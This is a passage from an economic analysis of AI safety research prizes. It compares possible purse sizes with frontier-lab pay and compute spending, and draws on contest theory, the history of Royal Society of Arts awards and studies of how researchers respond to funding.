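ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) gives a lower figure for elite specialists, 20 million yuan (just under $3 million). The two reports may describe different groups, since the first counts only a few people at the top of each company. American labs probably have a similar pay structure, with higher pay at each level.

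The investor Jason Calacanis claimed on a podcast that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in shares over four years, or $10 million a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026). This is one of the weakest American reports of the autumn, because it is a second-hand story about one person. Even if true, it is little evidence of what graduates usually earn.

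### Pay outside the labs

Universities, safety non-profits and government institutes rarely have shares to give, so their researchers' compensation is nearly all salary. These researchers are more likely to enter for a prize than those at frontier labs.

Britain's AI Security Institute advertised most of its research posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, or about $85,000 to $190,000. The maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale was about $195,000 that year, although agencies have special powers to pay some experts more. In American universities, a new postdoctoral researcher on the National Institutes of Health scale earned a little over $60,000, and computer science departments often pay more. Some non-profits that compete with the labs for engineers pay over $200,000.

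Independent researchers can receive much less. The eight grants in the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round averaged $16,500. In San Francisco, where many of the labs and safety groups are, the average one-bedroom flat now rents for $4,400 a month according to IT之家, so the average grant would cover less than four months' rent.

### Three reference pay levels

Later comparisons need one round annual figure for each kind of entrant:

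- An academic or non-profit researcher earns $150,000. This is an assumption from a handful of pay scales, and the people it stands for vary widely. A new postdoc may earn less than half as much, and an experienced engineer at a well-funded non-profit may earn considerably more.
- A typical lab researcher earns $1 million. The cash part is fairly firm, because the labs publish their salary ranges. The share part is less so. Anthropic's average of $1.28 million includes non-researchers, which pulls it down, and a few huge awards, which pull it up. Google DeepMind's lower salaries are a reason to round down. Anywhere from $500,000 to $2 million would be reasonable, depending on the lab, the person's seniority and the share price.
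- A top recruit earns $25 million. This is a guess between the $10 million to $15 million in the 2026 reports and the $75 million a year implied by WIRED's highest figure. It applies to very few people, and much of the money depends on share prices and performance targets.

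## What do frontier labs spend on compute?

The labs spend far more on compute than on their researchers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Its staff costs for the same quarter were $1.7 billion, about a sixth as much, according to Kabir's report on the company's listing documents.

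### What the money buys

Labs need compute to run experiments, train the models they release, and serve customers. Researchers first test ideas on a smaller scale and do rehearsals, called "derisking runs", to find problems before they become expensive. The final training run then produces the released model. Serving customers, also called inference, means running that model each time someone sends it a request.

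Some compute doesn't fit neatly into any of these uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for labs to disclose how they use their chips. Its categories include AI agents that a lab's own staff use, classifiers that detect misuse, and idle chips, such as spares and new racks not yet switched on.

The research group Epoch AI has published the clearest breakdown of a frontier lab's compute spending, which covers OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference, or $6.8 billion in total. The research figure is uncertain because press reports said only that OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, at $1 billion a year, and Epoch AI assumed two years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion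 of research and development.

Final training runs probably took a small part of that $5 billion in research and development compute. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, the highest give $1.2 billion, and values near the middle give roughly $400 million, or 8 percent of the $5 billion. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, needed much less. Most of the money must therefore have gone on experiments, failed attempts and models that OpenAI released later or not at all.

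These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses that year, and the main finding would hold even if the numbers were well off.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

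OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The $19 billion covers researchers as well as chips. For compute alone, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports of $16 billion in cloud spending.

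*OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), a Reuters report in The Manila Times, gives a much lower figure for OpenAI's 2025 spending, $8 billion. This matches OpenAI's reported loss excluding non-cash items, so it is probably the amount of cash OpenAI spent beyond its income, not its total spending.

The same report says OpenAI's inference costs rose fourfold in 2025. Applying that increase to the 2024 estimate gives about $7 billion for inference and leaves about $9 billion of the $16 billion for research and development. The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers would then have risen from about a quarter to nearly half. This calculation is rough because the two sources may count inference differently.

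In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Quartz, it spent about $30 million in 2017. OpenAI has set a target of spending roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030. If the target counts from the start of 2026 and Brockman's figure is right, OpenAI would have to average almost $140 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. The target is only a plan, and it depends on revenue that OpenAI doesn't have yet.

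Anthropic's compute spending started lower than OpenAI's and has grown faster. It was $433 million in 2023, according to You, who calculates that it has grown about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. For 2025, Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute out of $9.7 billion in total. The total is uncertain because Epoch AI relied on Anthropic's own "optimistic" forecasts of that year's revenue and losses.

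| Lab | Period | Compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Executive's testimony |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | Estimate from investor documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $16 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $50 billion | Executive's projection |
| Anthropic | 2023 | $433 million | Epoch AI data |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | Estimate from company projections |
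| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI data |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion in a year, partly because of high prices. According to Anthropic's listing documents, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5 billion of the quarter's costs came from compute under short-term contracts, which is significantly more expensive than compute under long-term ones. As its longer contracts begin, Anthropic could therefore get more chips for the same money.

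Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Rijo reports that this spending is spread over the next two decades. If it were spread evenly, it would be about $45 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic already spends, but the payments are unlikely to be even.

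### Google and Meta

Spending by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is harder to determine because their parent companies own the chips and use them for many other things. The largest cloud and internet companies expect capital spending of nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Comparing a safety prize with that total would exaggerate the gap, because some of the money pays for capacity that will open in later years, and much of the capacity will serve other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the total to those two labs' own compute bills would count some chips twice.

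Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute that each lab uses, whoever owns it. The unit is the H100-equivalent, meaning as much computing power as one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's estimates in May were for the end of 2025:

- Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were running. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of the total, counting the compute that serves its models to cloud customers.
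- Meta owned about 2.3 million. In mid-2025 roughly half of its compute served the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but Meta has since moved more of it to frontier AI and rented more from other companies.
- OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic at least 1 million, nearly all of it rented.

Google DeepMind therefore had about as much compute as OpenAI, and Meta's lab probably had less. At the prices OpenAI paid, Google DeepMind's compute for 2025 would also have cost roughly $16 billion. Google probably spent less, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

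### Why one training run costs so little of the budget

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high.

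A rough conversion into dollars is possible. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour this costs about $140 million. Epoch AI reports that rental prices have risen by about 30 percent this year, which would bring the cost to $180 million. Most of the year's Claude models would have cost less than this to train, since 10^26 is an upper limit for them. Anthropic spends $140 million on compute in about 31 hours.

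The limit applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had previously guessed that one family of Claude models needed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and halved the guess after the disclosure. According to backslashN, who started the discussion, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, in which a model learns to predict text.

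A lab's yearly compute budget exceeds the cost of a single run partly because the lab pays for its whole fleet all year, while a run uses part of the fleet for a few months. Customers use much of the rest. Labs also need many experiments to find better methods, which can be worth more than a bigger run. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Kaplan's essay. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. OpenAI's o3 was about as good at predicting text as GPT-4o and scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Epoch AI assumed that an early version of o3 needed only 1 to 30 percent of the compute that went into its underlying model.

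The cost of a final training run understates the cost of competing with a lab. An offer of $100 million from a government would cover most of the price of a 10^26-operation run, but a team that rented the chips would still lack the experimental results that make such a run worthwhile.

### How long a purse would last

At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $137 million a day on compute, or $5.7 million an hour. A $10 million prize would pay for about an hour and three quarters of that compute.

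| Purse | OpenAI in 2024 ($6.8 billion a year) | Anthropic in autumn 2026 ($40 billion a year) | OpenAI in 2026 ($50 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 hour 17 minutes | 13 minutes | 11 minutes |
| $10 million | 13 hours | 2 hours 11 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $20 million | 26 hours | 4 hours 23 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| $100 million | 5.4 days | 22 hours | 17 hours 30 minutes |

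Even $100 million would pay for less than a day of compute at either lab's current rate. In 2017, $20 million would have paid for eight months of OpenAI's compute. If compute spending triples every year, a prize that the sponsor pays two years after announcing it will cover a ninth of the time it would have covered at the start.

These times show the difference in scale, but no prize sponsor is trying to buy a lab's entire compute. A fairer comparison is between a prize purse and what the labs spend on safety.

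### How much compute goes to safety

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so the dollar amount depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between research and serving customers. If half goes to research, safety gets about 3 percent of the total, which at the third-quarter rate is $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. A $20 million prize pool would equal about six days of that spending, and a $100 million pool about a month.

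The estimate covers only one week, and the share could be quite different in a week when a large training run was using most of the research chips. The share also depends on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would class any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it makes them safer too, and they admit that the line is hard to draw. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, but for now the estimate is its own. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

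In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to give it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent.

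The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had already secured. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, or little more than 1 percent of what OpenAI was using two years later. The pledge may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure. Even so, OpenAI is growing so fast that a fixed share of its current compute soon becomes a small share of its total.

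### What outside projects need

Most safety projects outside the labs need very little compute by comparison. At $2 to $2.60 per H100-hour, some typical kinds of work might cost:

- **About $2,500 to test how models behave.** This assumes 1,000 tasks, ten models and 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words by which labs bill) per task, at $5 per million tokens. Long tasks for AI agents can cost many times more.
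- **$70,000 to $90,000 to study the inside of an open model** on a server with eight H100s, running without a break for six months. The largest open models need several such servers.
- **$370,000 to $490,000 to train models for an experiment** on 256 H100s for a month.

These figures are illustrative, and a careful team could often spend less by renting chips only when it needs them. By these estimates, $20 million, which OpenAI spends on compute in three and a half hours, could pay for more than 200 of the six-month interpretability projects. It would not buy any of those researchers access to the internals of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, because the labs don't sell that access.

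These costs are large for someone working alone. The average grant in the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round, $16,500, would rent an eight-chip server for five or six weeks and leave nothing to live on. A theorist can ignore these costs, but many independent researchers won't be able to afford to compete for a prize for experimental work unless the sponsor also provides compute credits.

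## How large must a purse be to beat a salary?

On money alone, a prize beats a salary when a team's average winnings cover the pay its members give up and the compute they buy. Suppose k people work on the prize for t years, each giving up pay of w a year, and the team spends c on compute. Entering then costs k·w·t + c, whether or not the team wins. If the team has a chance p of winning and the winner takes the whole purse V, its average winnings are p·V. At the break-even purse the two are equal:

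V = (k·w·t + c) ÷ p

If five new postdocs give up salaries of $60,000 each to work on a prize for a year and spend $100,000 on compute, the attempt costs them $400,000. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, they need a $4 million purse to break even. Past contests have offered roughly those odds. SafeBench rewarded about 8 percent of its entries and AI Alignment Awards about 10 percent, although the chance of a top award was lower in both.

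| Team of five, working for one year | Pay each gives up | Compute | Cost of entering | Break-even purse at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New postdocs | $60,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Typical academics or non-profit staff | $150,000 | $100,000 | $850,000 | $8.5 million |
| Typical lab researchers | $1 million | $1 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| Top recruits, low estimate of pay | $10 million | $1 million | $51 million | $510 million |
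| Top recruits, middle estimate of pay | $25 million | $1 million | $126 million | $1.26 billion |

Governments have offered prizes of $4 million before. A $60 million prize would be about double DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and a US agency would have to notify Congress before offering it. A prize for top recruits would have to be more than four times what Congress set aside for carbon-capture prizes, even on the low estimate of their pay.

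Compute is a quarter of the postdocs' costs but only 2 percent of the top recruits'. Free compute would lower the postdocs' break-even purse to $3 million, but would barely lower it for a team whose members earn $10 million each.

### Longer odds and longer projects

The result depends heavily on p, which is also the number that entrants know least about.

| Chance of winning | New postdocs | Lab researchers | Top recruits at $10 million |
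|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $800,000 | $12 million | $102 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $30 million | $255 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $60 million | $510 million |
| 5% | $8 million | $120 million | $1.02 billion |
| 1% | $40 million | $600 million | $5.1 billion |

A team has to both solve the problem and beat its rivals, so p can be very small. If there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will meet the sponsor's target, and ten equally good teams try, each has a 5 percent chance of winning. It would be 10 percent if one of them were certain to meet the target.

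Project length matters slightly less, provided the compute bill stays the same. At one-in-ten odds, the three purses rise to $7 million, $110 million and $1.01 billion for a two-year project, and fall to $2.5 million, $35 million and $260 million for a six-month project.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of winning a team would need to make a given purse worth entering for. For $20 million, the postdocs need a 2 percent chance and the lab researchers need 30 percent. For $100 million, the lab researchers need 6 percent and the top recruits need 51 percent. At $1 million, the lab researchers would lose money even if they were certain to win.

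These calculations assume that the winner takes the whole purse. If a sponsor splits the purse and a team thinks it is equally likely to finish in any place, its average winnings don't change. A team that expects to win either the top award or nothing is worse off. If the top award were a fifth of the purse, as in SafeBench, a team of postdocs with that expectation would need a total purse of $20 million, and the lab researchers would need $300 million.

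### What the formula leaves out

Winning can bring reputation and better-paid work later, and the break-even purse falls by whatever these are worth to the team. Suppose a win would add $200,000 to each postdoc's later earnings, or $1 million for the team. A purse of $3 million would then be enough. Benefits that every entrant gets reduce the purse by much more, because they don't depend on winning. At one-in-ten odds, a guaranteed dollar is worth as much as ten more dollars in the purse. If the year's work gives each postdoc a publishable paper worth $20,000 to their career, the team gains $100,000 whether or not it wins, and the purse can again fall by $1 million. Lab researchers already have good jobs and often a reputation, so the same benefits would take little off their $60 million break-even purse.

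Risk aversion, by contrast, can greatly increase the purse needed. In the $4 million example, each postdoc gives up a certain $80,000 for a one-in-ten chance of $800,000, a trade few people would make. Economists often assume that every doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a postdoc who would end the year with $200,000 by staying in work, or $120,000 by entering and losing, would need to win about $20 million, and the team nearly $100 million. If each postdoc would otherwise end the year with $1 million, the team would need a purse of only $6 million. The $100 million figure is too high for anyone who can count on finding another job, because future earnings cushion the loss. Still, the people who cost least to hire may be among the hardest to attract with a prize.

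Overconfidence offsets some of this. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) cites experiments in which overconfident people were more likely to choose competitive settings. A team that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning, when the real chance is 10 percent, will enter for half the break-even purse. A contest may therefore attract more entrants than the formula predicts, and those entrants may be somewhat overconfident.

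Entrants also have to wait for their money, and may never get it. Suppose the sponsor pays three years after the team does the work, the team could have earned 10 percent a year on its money, and there is a 10 percent chance that the sponsor never pays. The purse must then be about 1.48 times as large (1.1³ ÷ 0.9). The postdocs' figure rises to $5.9 million and the lab researchers' to $89 million. Entrants can lose the money through bankruptcy, as the Future Fund's did, but some sponsors have promised more than they had from the start. The Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, listed prizes for useful inventions every year. In the early 1760s it promised an average of £12,862 a year, while its income was £4,083 (Khan 2017, *Prestige and Profit*). The Society probably expected most of its prizes to go unclaimed.

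Employment contracts can rule out entry, however large the purse. Employers commonly restrict outside work and claim ownership of related inventions. California law lets employees keep what they invent in their own time with their own equipment, unless the invention relates to the employer's business, which at an AI lab could include most safety research. A lab researcher may therefore have to resign to enter, which can cost more than a year's pay. In the earlier example, a researcher's shares tripled in price, raising total compensation from $900,000 to $1.9 million a year. If the researcher leaves after the first year, spends a year on the prize and returns on the original terms, they lose $1.9 million for the year away and another $1 million in each of the next two years, because the new shares are granted at the higher price. Five such researchers would need a purse of $205 million at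 one-in-ten odds of winning, about twice what the formula gives if it counts only the year away.

Part-time entry is much cheaper. People who keep their jobs and work in the evenings give up no pay, so w is zero and the team needs to recover only its compute. Five lab researchers who needed just $20,000 of compute would break even with a $200,000 purse. But ten hours a week for a year is about 500 hours each, and if they valued their free time at $100 an hour, the purse would have to be $2.5 million larger. A small prize can attract highly paid people to a puzzle that takes a weekend, but part-time teams will struggle against rivals who work on the problem all year.

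### Why a larger purse draws more rivals

Raising the purse changes p as well as V, because more teams enter. Economists often analyse this with the Tullock contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the award of a prize as one example. In the simplest version, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, measured in money. A team that spends $1 million of a $5 million total has a one-in-five chance.

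If a team spends x and the total is X, the team's average gain is V·x/X − x. Each extra dollar buys a smaller improvement in its chances than the one before. The team stops when another dollar would bring back exactly a dollar in average winnings, which happens when V·(X − x)/X² = 1. With n identical teams, X is n times x, and solving for x gives

x = V·(n − 1)/n².

Total effort is therefore V·(n − 1)/n. Two teams spend half the purse between them, and ten teams spend nine-tenths of it. Each team's average gain is V/n², which also follows from the general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

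Now suppose each team must spend a fixed amount F before it can compete at all, for instance on learning the subject and setting up its software. Teams keep entering until the average gain has fallen to F, so n is the square root of V/F. If F is $100,000, the results are:

| Purse | Teams | Each team's chance | Effort per team | Total effort | Total set-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 5 | 20% | $400,000 | $2 million | $500,000 |
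| $10 million | 10 | 10% | $900,000 | $9 million | $1 million |
| $40 million | 20 | 5% | $1.9 million | $38 million | $2 million |

Each time the purse quadruples, the number of teams doubles and each team's chance of winning halves. Teams work harder for the larger prize, but on average they are no better off after costs.

In every row, effort and set-up costs add up to exactly the purse. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) explains why total spending can't be higher. Anyone can stay out at no cost, so nobody enters expecting to lose money. The entrants' chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so their average winnings add up to the purse, and their total costs can't exceed it. In some contests the entrants do best by choosing their effort partly at random, and then total spending can exceed the purse in a single contest but not on average.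 Cornes and Hartley count opportunity costs as entry fees and find that when those fees are low, total spending nearly equals the purse.

Entrants may also spend much less than the purse. The simple version assumes that the hundredth hour of work costs no more than the first. If doubling a team's effort instead quadruples its cost, a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) implies that ten teams will together spend only 45 percent of the purse. Such steeply rising costs seem realistic for small research teams, whose members get tired and can't quickly hire more people.

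If entrants care only about the money and judge their chances correctly, a sponsor should therefore expect at most about a dollar's worth of work per dollar of purse. At one-in-ten odds, a $60 million purse would pay for a year's work by ten lab teams, which would together give up $60 million to enter. The teams that together spent over $100 million on the $10 million Ansari X Prize must have had other reasons for entering or misjudged their chances.

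Much research is more like a search than a race, with a team trying one idea after another and submitting the best. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model such a contest and also find that total spending equals the purse. If each attempt costs $10,000 and the purse is $1 million, the entrants make about 100 attempts in total. Two teams would make about 50 each, and ten teams about ten each. This assumes that teams can make as many attempts as they like. With a deadline or a limit on attempts, total spending is below the purse, and the teams keep some of the purse as profit.

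### Whether to limit the number of entrants

A larger field makes each team less likely to win, so a sponsor might do better by keeping some teams out. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) models research tournaments, in which contestants look for the innovation that the sponsor values most. Open entry was not the best policy in this model, because each researcher did less work as the number of contestants grew.

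Fullerton and McAfee (1999) went further and found that two competitors are best for a large class of contests. Every additional team has set-up costs, which the purse must be large enough to cover. With so few places, choosing the right contestants becomes very important. Fullerton and McAfee show that common types of auction would often fail to select the most capable contestants, and propose one that does.

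Ozdenoren and Erkurt have since found a mistake in Taylor's argument. An extra rival makes a prize harder to win, which discourages effort, but also raises the standard for a winning entry. When attempts are cheap and limited in number, the higher standard has the larger effect, and teams become choosier about what they submit. Taylor's derivation left this out. As the field grows, discouragement eventually outweighs the higher standard, so Taylor's conclusion still holds for large enough contests.

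In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. A large field is therefore less of a problem for a sponsor who wants one excellent solution than for one who wants good work from everyone.

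A contest with only two entrants would suit AI safety badly in most cases. Sponsors use prizes largely because they don't know who will solve a problem, and an auction would favour well-funded teams over postdocs with good ideas. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also find that larger fields can be better when attempts are limited and a few results are far more valuable than the rest. Safety research may well be like this, since one good idea can be worth more than many competent papers.

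Sponsors can get most of the benefit of a small field by opening the first round to everyone and making it cheap to enter. If 100 postdoc teams each worked for a year, they would give up $40 million in pay and compute. If each spent two weeks on a proposal and the sponsor chose ten to work the full year, the teams would give up a little over $5 million in total. A purse of about that size could attract all 100. But the judges would have to pick the finalists from proposals, which is the same difficulty a grant committee faces.

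### One prize or several?

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a sponsor should divide £100 between first and second place, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela study this question in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2000). They assume that contestants differ in ability, that each knows only their own ability, and that the sponsor wants to maximize total effort.

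Moving money from first prize to second makes the most able contestants try less hard, because the prize they expect to win is smaller and coming second is less of a loss. It makes middling contestants try harder, because second place is within their reach. If each extra hour of work is no more of a burden than the last, the lost effort outweighs the added effort and the whole purse should go to the winner. If each extra hour is more of a burden than the last, several prizes may be better. This remains true even if the sponsor uses entry fees to keep out the least able.

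Later work adds reasons to divide the purse. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize draws the most total effort when luck plays a modest part, but that sharing the purse is better when rare, extreme luck can outweigh everything else. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* extends Moldovanu and Sela's analysis to risk-averse contestants and describes conditions in which nearly everyone should get a prize. In Freeman and Gelber's experiment (*Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, 2010), people solved the most mazes when there were several prizes of different sizes, fewer when there was a single large prize, and the fewest when their pay didn't depend on results.

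Sponsors who use a shortlist may want to share the money even more widely. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) recommends giving equal prizes to everyone on the shortlist except one to get the most total effort from the group. With ten finalists, nine would get the same amount. Nine equal prizes would make little sense for a sponsor who wants one working device for verifying how a data centre uses its chips, rather than the most total effort.

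Several prizes are probably best for a safety contest aimed at postdocs and independent researchers. These entrants have little money to lose and limited time, and luck strongly affects which research ideas work. A single large prize is better suited to an engineering problem, particularly if the likely entrants are companies that can survive a loss.

### Who enters first

The people with the worst alternatives have the most reason to enter. Suppose a sponsor offers $20 million and every team of five is equally able. Entering costs a postdoc team $400,000, so postdoc teams will keep entering until there are 50 of them, each with a 2 percent chance of winning. At those odds, a team of typical academics would lose about $450,000 on average and a lab team about $5.6 million, so both stay away. Cornes and Hartley prove a similar result for large Tullock contests. When there are many potential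 entrants of each type, those who get the most from each dollar do most of the spending, and under some conditions all of it.

A lab team costs 15 times as much as a postdoc team, so it needs to be 15 times as likely to win for the same expected return on its spending. It probably isn't on a mathematical problem that needs only a laptop. But it could easily be on a problem that requires access to the inside of a frontier model, because an outside team may have almost no chance.

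This kind of selection is harmful when pay reflects the ability the sponsor wants, because the prize then appeals most to the people the sponsor least wants to attract. Economists call this adverse selection. But labs pay for skills that help them build and sell models. A mathematician who works on the theory of corrigibility may earn little because no company needs the results, and may also be exactly the person the sponsor wants. In that case, the mathematician is cheap to attract, and the low pay is not a sign of poor work.

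### Inventors who preferred patents

Khan studied what happened when inventors had a better alternative to a prize. The Royal Society of Arts gave thousands of cash awards and medals during Britain's industrial revolution. It refused to reward patented inventions and made winners give up any claim to a patent, so inventors had to choose between an award and a patent. Khan took a random sample of about 2,500 awards made between 1754 and 1850 and checked them against patent law and patent records.

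Only 14.8 percent of the awards were for patentable inventions, and even in manufacturing the share was 37.3 percent. The average cash award in the eighteenth century was about £17, slightly more than average yearly earnings in 1750 but far less than a successful patent could bring in. Khan concludes that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually patented them, while people with less valuable ideas applied to the Society for prizes.

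Individual cases support this. The Society's committee voted to give John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, 20 guineas for improved window shutters, but he turned it down and chose a patent instead. The engineer Bryan Donkin won two gold medals for minor machines but patented major inventions in printing. A prize for ironmaking failed to produce results. Robert Dossie, a supporter of the Society, explained that only the owners of large works could have met its requirements, and that they had "infinitely greater inducements than the sum offered". Raising the sum sometimes helped. The Society increased its prize for marbled paper from £10 to £100 after potential applicants complained, and later made several payments.

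Khan also looked at which technologies became important later, and found that gold and silver medals tended to go to fields in which inventors took out fewer patents up to 1890. This evidence is weaker because, as Khan acknowledges, there are other possible explanations, such as the Society's own tastes. Between 1754 and 1782 more than half of the prize money went to painting, sculpture and other "polite arts", which rarely produced anything patentable. The low share of patentable awards therefore partly reflects what the committees wanted to reward, as well as what inventors chose to submit.

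The parallel with AI safety is close for work that labs can use commercially. People who are good at making models follow instructions, for example, can earn high salaries. A prize of a few million dollars on the same subject would probably attract mostly people the labs hadn't hired, and minor results from people who had better uses for their best ideas.

In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. A winner of the Society's prizes had to give up the patent, but a postdoc who wins a safety prize can still take a job at a lab, and may get a better offer because of it. Morris had also already designed the shutters and knew roughly what they were worth when he chose, whereas a researcher chooses between a salary and a prize before knowing whether the research will work. That uncertainty makes the salary more attractive to cautious people, but it also lets a prize attract someone with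 an excellent idea that nobody has yet recognised.

The Society's prizes succeeded mostly in areas where patents were unavailable. In 1802 it gave a medal and cash to Henry Greathead, a builder of early lifeboats. Some safety research is similar, because it helps everyone and gives no company much to sell. Examples include a proof that a popular alignment method cannot work and a test that exposes a dangerous flaw in every lab's models. For problems like these, the sponsor is competing with academic pay and the researcher's other interests, so a purse of $4 million to $8.5 million may be enough.

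## Do skilled researchers change direction for money?

Researchers know some subjects better than others and enjoy some work more, but the break-even purse is calculated as if only pay mattered to them. Economists have measured how strongly money influences researchers' choice of work in two settings, biomedical grants and bounties for software flaws, with very different results. Scientists wanted about four times the funding to make a small change of subject, whereas security researchers reported about ten times as many top-tier flaws per month after Google tripled its highest reward.

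### The price of a new subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much it costs to get a scientist to change subject. Scientists can propose almost any project in the NIH's open competitions, while its targeted calls set money aside for a particular subject, such as new technology for studying the microbes in the human body.

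In *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2024) shows that applications to targeted funding calls were further from the applicants' earlier work than applications to open calls, were more likely to win, and won larger awards. If scientists could change subject easily, they would crowd into the targeted calls until this advantage disappeared. The advantage has persisted, which reflects how hard it is for them to change subject.

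To measure how far each scientist would have to change direction, Myers compared the text of the calls with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Two documents count as similar when both focus heavily on the same rare topics.

Myers then used about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call to estimate how the chance of applying depended on similarity, the money in the call and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. The average chance was about 1 in 1,800. A call with more money attracts more rivals, which deters some scientists, so an estimate that ignores rivals understates the effect of money. Myers could not observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so the study estimated the number by predicting everyone's chance of applying from the other variables and adding up the predictions for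 all the other scientists. In one version, accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 percent.

The similarity of a call to a researcher's existing work still mattered much more than the money. According to the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money, depending on the version. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore appeals mostly to the few people already working on something very close to it.

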